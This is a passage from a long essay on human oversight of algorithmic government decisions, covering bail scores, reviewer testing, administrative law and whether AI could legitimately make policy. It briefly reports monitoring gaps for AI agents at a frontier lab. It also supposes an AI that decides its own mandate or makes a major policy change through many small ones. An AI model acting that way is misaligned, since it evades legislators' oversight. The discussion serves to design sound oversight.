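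The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

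In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the advice did not change how much they trusted it. Officers like these might correct a faulty system, but they would also resist a fair one that contradicted their prejudices.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether human overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. They earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants performed in an arithmetic task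 or repaid a loan. A third of the professionals decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Those who decided without AI had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led people to discriminate against both women and Italians. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice.

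Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their results show that overseers who distrust a system can still pass on its bias, because the few decisions its advice changes can all shift in the same direction. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

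### Judges and bail scores

Bail decisions provide the best evidence on how officials use such advice in real cases. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant or impose conditions such as cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to go free. The decision depends largely on whether the judge expects the defendant to return to court and commit no crimes in the meantime.

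Researchers can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets around much of this problem by comparing judges who received similar cases. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70, researchers can use the lenient judge's 20 additional releases to estimate how some of the people the strict judge jailed would have behaved.

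Researchers using New York data estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) attributes the potential gain to judges' errors in assessing risk. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from every level of risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

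These simulations replaced the judge with an algorithm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of one that only advised the judge. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, scores defendants on their age and eight facts about their criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the PSA in a random half of cases. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though the PSA may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

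*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 percent when the judge had. The share of defendants who had to pay cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 and 25.6 percent, and seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

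Virginia used a risk score for a different decision, sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state aimed to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid imprisonment. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges therefore responded to the score, but they followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Total imprisonment stayed the same, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

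*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from the newest trial, held in four Utah counties where judges set bail from paper files without a hearing. The judges were harsher than the PSA. When they did not see its recommendation, they demanded cash bail against a PSA recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of all cases. When they saw it, the figure fell to 46.1 percent, a larger change than in Wisconsin. The more harm one thinks cash bail does compared with a new crime, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

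### Why better predictions did not produce better decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues based the New York estimate on a machine-learning model trained on a large set of past cases, whereas most risk scores that courts use are simple points systems. A court that adopts the PSA because of that estimate is relying on evidence about a different tool.

Judges also had aims that the scores left out. Young people reoffend more often, so they got higher risk scores in Virginia, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed it fully. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Some of what looked like poor prediction by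 judges may therefore have been disagreement about the objective.

Like Allegheny County's housing score, a bail score predicts what will happen without the intervention, not how much the intervention would change that outcome. Suppose bail would lower one defendant's risk of rearrest from 40 to 38 percent and another's from 25 to 5 percent. The score ranks the first defendant as higher risk, but bail would reduce the second defendant's risk by ten times as much. Imai and colleagues propose scores that compare the outcomes with and without bail.

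Even a very accurate system may work poorly with a person. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who either handles a case or hands it to software without checking the result. Suppose half of a benefit office's claims are simple and half are complicated, and the caseworker hands over whichever kind the software does better.

| Who decides | Errors on simple claims | Errors on complicated claims | Average alone | Average with the caseworker |
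|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 10% | 4% | 7% | – |
| System A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| System B | 1% | 15% | 8% | 2.5% |

System B is the least accurate of the three alone but the best partner, because the caseworker never needs System A's skill with complicated claims. The benefit depends on the caseworker knowing which claims are simple. An office that bought software based on its average accuracy would choose System A.

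### Green's objection and what reviewers need

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight role they are given. The requirement still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed system that it could not have defended if it were fully automated. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the system.

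The bail trials support part of this argument, since they show little sign that judges stopped thinking for themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take them as evidence against widespread automation bias in court. But oversight rules are meant to correct mistaken scores, and judges who often override scores may not be overriding the ones that are mistaken.

Defenders of human review reply that it can work under the right conditions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports that child welfare experts in the UK corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The results may differ because the two groups had different resources for judging the advice.

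Human reviewers need independent information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. Michigan's unemployment staff added no independent information, because they checked the computer's averages by averaging wages themselves.

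Reviewers also need time. An official who signs 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, including reading the file. AI companies face this problem on a larger scale when they supervise their own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

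Officials with the authority to refuse a system's recommendation must also be protected from blame for refusing. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have. A low risk score can protect a lenient judge from blame, and the researchers suggest this as one reason why sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia introduced a score meant to allow longer ones. The same incentive would discourage an official from overriding a warning. If the official overrides it and is wrong, there will be a record that they ignored the system, but nobody is likely to blame them for following it.

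Green's objection is strongest against rules that require a signature but not these conditions. A public body that meets the conditions has a good answer to it, but meeting them costs money, and agencies often buy software to save staff time.

### Finding out whether review works

The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but it can't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. The official in the earlier example changed 50 of 1,000 recommendations and increased the number of mistakes from 50 to 60. A colleague who changed 45 wrong recommendations and 5 correct ones would have the same 5 percent override rate but leave only 10 mistakes.

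A very low override rate is also ambiguous. The Swiss officers accepted 97 percent of refugee placements, including random ones. They were not necessarily making mistakes, because their usual procedure was little better than chance. But their acceptance rate is no evidence that they would have noticed a fault in the software.

An agency can learn more by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and comparing officials' decisions with those in cases where they saw it. A trial of this kind in Wisconsin showed that the judge would have agreed with most of the PSA's recommendations without seeing them. Ben-Michael and colleagues also prove that such a trial can measure the change in the judge's error rate, even though nobody knows what the defendants who had to pay bail would have done if released without it. The defendants must not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing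 could change their behaviour.

An agency can directly measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting some. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. If a benefit office inserted 50 wrong recommendations and its staff caught 30, the true detection rate would probably be between 46 and 72 percent. The office would have to intercept the 20 that staff missed before they affected anyone. The planted mistakes should resemble those the software makes. The office should also track how often staff reject correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake.

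Results like these could determine when an agency relaxes its oversight. Utah is trying a version of this in medicine, in a pilot that began in October 2026. An AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

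Acne creams are a sensible place to begin, because most mistakes will be mild and a doctor can change the treatment. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of the first 500 patients would be affected. And if a physician approved everything, the record would look the same as if the AI had made no mistakes. Planting a few errors in the first stage would test whether physicians catch them, which would make the later stages easier to justify.

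### The duty to inquire

English law allows a challenge to an official who signs without knowing whether the advice is any good. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry the plan out. He thought the council had too little time to select pupils for the grammar schools, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether it could select them without the teachers' help. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

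*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that this duty applies to officials who adopt AI recommendations. Where a recommendation materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more an authority relies on the system, the more it needs to know about it. Applying the duty in this way would help fill a gap in British data protection law, which gives people specific safeguards when software alone makes a significant decision about them, but not when a person is meaningfully involved.

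Suppose a council officer refuses a Blue Badge because software rated the applicant's difficulties as minor. If the developers tested the software only on people who have trouble walking, its accuracy for them is little evidence of its accuracy for someone like Mr M, who needs to park near a toilet. On Huq's argument, an officer who read Mr M's file carefully but never asked how the software was tested might still have failed to inquire.

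Courts leave authorities considerable freedom in deciding what to investigate. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. It would not intervene merely because further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can work for AI, because once an official relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability becomes essential to a rational decision.

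An applicant still has to discover that software influenced the decision and then bring a case. A council that had hidden the software's recommendations from its staff in some cases and planted mistakes in them in others could give the court much more evidence about the software and its reviewers than a council that had only collected signatures.

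## Would better results give an AI the right to make policy?

Software that awards parking permits applies goals that someone else chose, but setting income tax rates also requires choosing the goals. Some writers think that if an AI could make decisions of this second kind better than any parliament, its good results could justify giving it the power to make them. Others think that even a perfect record would not give it the right to rule.

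### The case from results

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues from three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. The second is that the society should adopt the policies that are best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies in some areas of science, engineering and economics. Sætra treats the third premise as a supposition about the future and considers the argument void until it comes true.

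To test the argument, Sætra imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box", which returns policies when people give it goals and constraints. The box significantly outperforms human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks the society would have little reason to refuse its help. Real AI is different because people build it, often for for-profit companies, so it would need close supervision.

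Sætra answers several objections by comparing AI with current governments rather than with an ideal one. Few citizens take part in making policy now, and more might join a debate about basic values than one about the details of a tax bill. Politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and judge them by their results. A rule that computers must never make decisions affecting people's wellbeing would forbid even a car's brake assistance. Sætra suggests ensuring accountability by having a human council supervise the system or by holding its makers legally responsible.

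This technocracy would leave people in charge of society's goals and able to take over if the system failed. But goals rarely determine which policy to choose. Suppose a parliament tells an AI to raise incomes and reduce poverty. One tax plan would raise average income by 3 percent and leave the income of the poorest tenth unchanged. Another would raise the average by 1 percent and the income of the poorest tenth by 5 percent. Unless parliament has also said how to weigh the two goals, the AI has to choose between the plans itself, which is the kind of decision Sætra reserves for people.

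*From Poisons to Antidotes* (2022) makes a different case for AI in government, based on the damage populism does to rights and checks on power. It argues that AI could free policymaking from catering to voters' often irrational and harmful concerns, and that this would probably be an improvement. The argument relies on output legitimacy, the kind that comes from good results.

The proposal is more cautious than that argument suggests. Parliament would choose which issues to hand over, and citizens would have to be able to understand and challenge the results. In one example, an algorithm estimates how many migrants would face torture if the government expelled them under a given set of criteria. Voters could then see what a popular policy would do and still choose it. Irrational demands can still influence policy through parliament as long as it controls the agenda, and taking that control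 away would violate the proposal's own conditions.

### When obedience helps people do what they should

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority could support the argument that better results give an AI the right to make policy. Suppose 100 farmers pump water from the same underground source. Each has good reason to leave enough for future years, but none knows how much is left or what the others will take. An AI that set a limit for each farm could help them all do what they already had reason to do.

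The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes the central test of Raz's service conception of authority as whether people would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by accepting an authority's directives than by following their own judgment. The authority should base its directives on those reasons. The directives then replace the reasons in people's deliberations, rather than being weighed alongside them.

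Replacement matters because people benefit from a more accurate authority only if they obey it when they disagree. Suppose a farmer is right 60 percent of the time about whether it is safe to pump, and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If she obeys only when she agrees with the AI, she does what she would have done without it and is still right 60 percent of the time. Raz allowed exceptions for clear mistakes, which people can often recognise without reconsidering every case.

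On this account, authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. A farmer who understands the water supply better than the AI may have no duty to follow its estimate, though she may still have reason to keep to a common plan. An AI that manages water well gains no authority over schools. For the same reason, Raz doubted that states have all the authority they claim.

Raz's central test doesn't require an authority to win an election, so it suits the argument that better results would give an AI the right to make policy. But the test also leads to odd conclusions. The philosopher Stephen Darwall points out that a client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, yet the adviser has no right to demand obedience. Raz replied that a power to create duties need not include a right to demand that people perform them. He could also say that people are free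 not to pursue the most money.

Thomas Christiano gives an example that is harder to answer. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. Following their orders helps him act on his own reasons for slowing production, but it seems perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams suggests that an authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. An AI might produce excellent policies without meeting either condition. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception can't convincingly explain the authority of democracies either.

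### Matters that people should decide for themselves

Raz himself limited the argument from results. Under his independence condition, a person or body lacks authority over a matter if it is more important for people to decide it for themselves than to decide it well. For example, government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but it would still be better for him to choose his own.

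A town could reasonably apply this to a war memorial. An AI might design one that more residents would like, but part of the memorial's value is that the town decided how to remember its dead. Insisting on the town's own judgment about whether its tap water is safe to drink would be much harder to defend. Many policies involve both kinds of question. The farmers might let an AI estimate how much water remains, but decide for themselves whether to give up their orchards to save a river.

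The condition is hard to extend from one person to a whole country. Someone who chooses a friend gets the friend they chose, but a single vote among 10 million almost never changes the result, and the losing side gets a policy it rejected. A possible answer comes from Anna Stilz, who argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their judgments and priorities, because otherwise much of their life can seem hostile and beyond their grasp. Even losing voters can have that interest met if they accept the procedure and the values behind it.

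The condition leaves open how much worse a decision people should accept in order to make it themselves. If an AI's pandemic plan would save 20,000 more lives than a government's, the government would need a very strong reason to prefer its own. The condition therefore protects choices about a community's character better than choices about how to prevent a disaster, though a pandemic plan can also involve choices about character, such as whether to close places of worship.

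### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he argues that this knowledge doesn't give them the right to rule. To someone who claims power because of their expertise, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's expertise, for example, is a good reason to take their advice, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

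Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund instead requires that a justification for political power be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. His test excludes views such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others, but it includes many reasonable views that are mistaken. Even if the Pope knew God's will, that would not justify forcing atheists to obey Catholic doctrine, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

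Estlund's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) applies the test to proposals to give educated people or economists more power. These groups may have other traits that distort their moral judgment, including some nobody has thought to check for. Citizens can reasonably worry about this even if the worry turns out to be wrong. They could have the same worry about an AI, whose training data or maker might have given it an undetected bias.

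The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that using the test came close to assuming that democracy is right.

Estlund argues that democracy's authority depends partly on how well it tends to decide. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin, since no one would have more influence than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth, and a democratic tax law can likewise bind someone whom it taxes unjustly. Democracy has to do better than chance and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. It doesn't have to outperform the wisest ruler,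 so the existence of a more accurate AI would not end its authority.

Defenders of expertise have tried to meet the objection without giving experts a right to rule. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already puts better-informed people in charge, in a way that avoids Estlund's objections. Jeffrey defends giving some power to specialised institutions, provided they offer citizens several workable options instead of a single order. An AI could do the same by offering three ways to meet a water target and letting each district choose one.

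Estlund's question can also be answered, as he says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006). A parliament could pass a law that lets an AI set the farmers' limits, and keep the power to repeal it. The AI's right to decide would then come from the law, and its skill would be parliament's reason for passing it. Estlund's objection therefore defeats the claim that an AI should have power because it knows best, but it allows an elected body to delegate. It would apply again if parliament delegated so much that electing someone else could no longer change how the country was governed.

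Public support alone would not give an AI the right to make policy either. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn that theorists often confuse the right to use automated systems with public acceptance of them. People might accept an AI's rule because they were content or had stopped paying attention.

### Better by whose standard?

Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programmes. The first would give 1,000 severely ill people two more years of life each. The second would give 4,000 less severely ill people one more year each. An AI that maximises years of life would choose the second, while one that puts the worst-off first would choose the first, and each could be said to get the better result by its own standard.

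Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to argue that some choices like this have no right answer. If the two programmes were exactly equal in value, adding one more patient to the first would make it better, but someone torn between them would probably still be torn. Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A society then has to commit to a priority, such as helping the worst-off, and an AI that chose for it would take away its chance to decide what kind of society to be.

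The argument doesn't prove that there is no right answer. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier will still be unsure after adding a sock to one, even though one suitcase is heavier. People torn between the programmes may likewise not know which is better, even though one is. But if a right answer exists and people can't find it, they also have no independent way to check that an AI has found it.

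Even where people agree on the standard, the better decision-maker may not get the better result. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, points out that different procedures can have different options available. Suppose farmers would evade strict limits set by an AI but accept them from an elected water board. The board could then save 8 million cubic metres of water with only its second-best plan, while the AI saves 6 million with the best plan open to it.

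Major policy choices are also too rare for observers to tell who makes them better. A country joins a currency union once, and nobody sees what would have happened if it had stayed out. Suppose ministers' major decisions turn out well 50 percent of the time, and an AI's would turn out well 60 percent of the time. Observers would need about 150 decisions by the AI to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At three decisions a year, that would take 50 years, and the country would have replaced the AI many times by then. Sætra's magical box avoids this problem only because Sætra assumes it has already passed rigorous tests.

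An AI can be tested on the parts of a decision that recur, such as forecasting tax revenue and hospital admissions. If it did this more accurately than the government's own experts for several years, its forecasts would deserve trust. But it might still be bad at choosing policies, because a policy can change the conditions that made the forecasts accurate.

Citizens also have to recognise who is better at making policy. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that citizens of a diverse society normally have reason to follow different experts, or none, so no expert gains general authority over everyone. The same argument would apply to AI models if people had good reasons to trust different ones.

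### What people have tried

In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind published an experiment called "Democratic AI", in which an AI designed a policy and people voted on it. Four players each received coins, and one player often received more than the others. They chose how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the players according to a rule.

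The researchers compared the AI's rule with three familiar ones. A libertarian rule returned 1.6 coins for each coin a player contributed. A strict egalitarian rule divided the fund equally. A liberal egalitarian rule paid players according to the share of their own coins that they had contributed. Suppose the rich player starts with 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three start with 4 and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the players finish with these amounts:

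| Rule | Rich player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Strict egalitarian | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to behave and vote like real ones, then trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes. When new groups of people tried the AI's rule and one of the others, a majority preferred the AI's. People also preferred it to the decisions of human referees. The rule mostly rewarded players for the share of their coins they contributed, and gave very little to anyone who contributed less than about half.

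The experiment shows that an AI can find a popular policy that people had not proposed. But the researchers chose popularity as the objective, and in a group with one rich player and three poorer ones, a rule can win a majority by taking from the rich player. They warned about this tyranny of the majority and said they were not arguing for government by AI. The game also let people try each policy for a few minutes and compare the results directly, which voters can rarely do with a tax system.

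The Habermas Machine leaves more of the decision to people. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024. Members of a small group write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to select one statement. Members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

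Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views were closer together after the discussion. The statements also took account of minority opinions. The machine helps a group find out what its members can agree on but has no power to put the result into effect. It can still influence the outcome, because the group reacts to a draft that emphasises some points and omits others. The machine also did not check whether the opinions were based on facts.

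In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a minister that would make public contracts free of corruption. The government did not explain how people would supervise its decisions. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, so Diella had no independent legal authority. Even a program that cannot be corrupted depends on the people who build it and choose its data. In December 2025 a court put the director of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging public tenders.

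Governments have also begun to use AI to draft rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a new office that would use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest changes, and said it expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials heard that the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, and the department's general counsel said it wanted "good enough" rules. This argument is about speed, so the case for letting the best policymaker decide does not support it. A person still has to approve the rule, but whoever writes the first draft chooses the definitions and exceptions that everyone else starts from.

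### Mechanism and policy

The computer scientist Bryan Ford would forbid such uses. In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), he borrows a principle from software design that separates tools from decisions about how to use them. Under his rule, AI may detect a car and measure its speed, or find houses in an aerial photograph, but it may not decide whether the police should stop the driver or even recommend which neighbourhoods they should watch more closely.

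Ford argues that people must be able to understand and contest the rules they live under, but the rules learned by a machine learning system are opaque. The system also absorbs biases from its data and treats the past as a guide to how people should behave. Ford further objects that an AI is an unelected guardian whose aims will diverge from the interests of the people it governs as those interests change. Ford rejects human sign-off as a solution because officials will tend to accept the AI's recommendation and blame the AI if it is wrong.

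The objection about the past is weaker than it was in 2020, because Democratic AI used records of how people played to search for a new rule instead of copying an old one. The objection about guardians is stronger, because it applies however capable the system becomes.

The weak point in Ford's argument is the line between mechanism and policy. Ford concedes that no technology is fully neutral, and a mechanism can set policy without anyone noticing. Suppose a government pays each district £100 for every home that software finds in aerial photographs. The software finds 95 percent of brick houses but only 70 percent of makeshift ones. A district with 1,000 brick houses receives £95,000, and one with 1,000 makeshift homes receives £70,000. Finding houses is a mechanism on Ford's account, but its errors leave poorer districts with less money than richer ones for the same number of homes. Officials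 therefore have to examine what depends on a tool's output before treating it as a mere tool.

### Conditions for a policymaking AI

Caputo accepts that AI may take part in policy and asks what constraints to put on it. He draws lessons from administrative law for AI that regulates AI, but they would also suit the AI that sets the farmers' water limits.

The legislature would first give the AI an intelligible principle, such as keeping the water above a certain level in 19 years out of 20 at the lowest cost to farmers. It should also say whether a pound lost by a small farm counts for more than a pound lost by a large one, so that fewer value judgments are left to the AI.

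The legislature would decide major questions itself, such as whether to end farming in a whole district. Caputo suggests that humans might need to make, or at least closely direct, some decisions, such as those on thresholds for critical risks from AI and the military use of autonomous AI. For lesser matters, an AI could do the research and propose a threshold for an accountable person to accept or reject.

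The AI would also have to give its reasons, as agencies do, and follow something like the "notice and comment" process, in which American agencies publish a proposed rule and respond to public comments. A farmer might know that a well had dried up before any sensor recorded it. If farmers' comments could change the limits, the process would give them a say and improve the AI's information.

These conditions answer Estlund's question better than good results do, because the AI's power comes from an elected body and people can see how the AI uses it. They work only if someone other than the AI interprets them. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Caputo says the court thought this deference gave agencies too much autonomy. An AI that decided for itself which questions were major would have even more autonomy, since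 it could set the limits of its own power.

An AI could also make a major change through many minor ones. If it cut the farmers' water by 2 percent a year, each cut might seem too small for the legislature to consider, but after 20 years the farmers would have lost a third of their water. The law should therefore measure each change from the last limit that people approved.

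## Which decisions need a human author however good the machine is?

Suppose a government's software makes fewer mistakes than officials do, for every group of people, and appeals correct most of its mistakes. Suppose also that parliament set the software's goals and can repeal the law that allows it. Objections about error would then have little force. There are still five arguments that a collective decision needs more than accuracy, and they lead to different conclusions about which decisions people must make themselves.

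### Somebody to answer for the decision

In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a man named Pintarich that he could settle his tax debt by paying about A$839,000. He paid, and the office later told him he still owed interest. An officer had produced the letter by typing details into a computer template, without deciding to waive the interest. In 2018 two of three federal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one.

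AI agents could make such cases common. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the risk that an agent raises a debt or cancels a licence without a basis in the statute, and that nobody can show that an officer made the decision.

Zeynep Engin and colleagues, in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, give the most developed argument that some decisions need a person for this reason. It runs roughly as follows:

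1. Legitimate authority requires somebody who is responsible for using it, and whom others can punish, remove or overrule.
2. Auditors can log and inspect what software does, but software can't bear responsibility.
3. For some decisions, a person can bear responsibility only by making the decision, not by supervising the software or reviewing its output later.
4. A person must therefore make those decisions, however capable the software is.

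Engin and colleagues use the term "non-delegable core" for the decisions that need a human author. These are decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that depends on circumstances nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include bail, child protection referrals and individual welfare claims. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues take no position on whether machines lack anything that affects the quality of a decision. They also warn that officials will find it harder to justify disagreeing with a system as its performance improves.

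Engin and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people wrote the rules, so decisions under the rules are human decisions. They reply that core decisions are those for which no rule written in advance is adequate, and that writing a principle doesn't make someone the author of its application to a case they never imagined. Another objection is that a second AI could check the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of authority without putting a person at the end of it. The strongest, in their view, is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this but reply that it improves what the system does without settling who answers for it.

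The reply about rules works for only one of the four criteria, moral judgment in unforeseen circumstances, because legislators can specify some coercive decisions completely. Hungary's automated speeding fines, for example, are coercive, but the rule behind them leaves almost nothing to judge. If coercion alone were enough, the core would include every such fine and most tax bills. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later research.

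The third premise also conflicts with how large governments already work. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld an official's wartime requisition of an English food factory on behalf of a minister who had not considered the case. Ministers had too many powers to use each one personally, so an official's decision counted in law as the minister's own, and the minister answered for it to Parliament. Perhaps ministers could answer for decisions made by software too, since they already answer for thousands made by officials they have never met.

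A minister can ask an official why they refused a claim, and an official can warn the minister that a policy is unlawful or resign rather than apply it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) points out that a person who delegates to an AI system, by contrast, often can't understand what it can do or how it decides. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, AI agents also act too fast and too often for any accountable official to review each act. Engin and colleagues add that designers, buyers, operators and overseers can all blame one another when something goes wrong.

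Under devolution, Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices. If an AI system failed patients in a Scottish hospital, voters might not know which government to blame.

Bureaucracies also spread blame. Robodebt involved many officials, and it still took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Software therefore differs from a bureaucracy only in degree in this respect, and a government can reduce the difference by naming one official who answers for each system and has the power to stop it. That would be enough for speeding fines, but not for sentencing an offender or taking a child from their parents. In those cases, the person who answers for the decision has to explain a moral judgment about one crime or one family, and they can't do so honestly if they never made it.

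### Reasons that the public can examine

A claimant may understand why she was refused a benefit and still be unable to tell whether the government is using its software properly. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that governments have a duty to explain their decisions to the whole community. Governing power is permissible only if those who hold it have proper authority and use it through legitimate procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to check that these conditions are met, and they can do so only if the powerful can explain how they decide. A government therefore may not rule through a system it can't explain.

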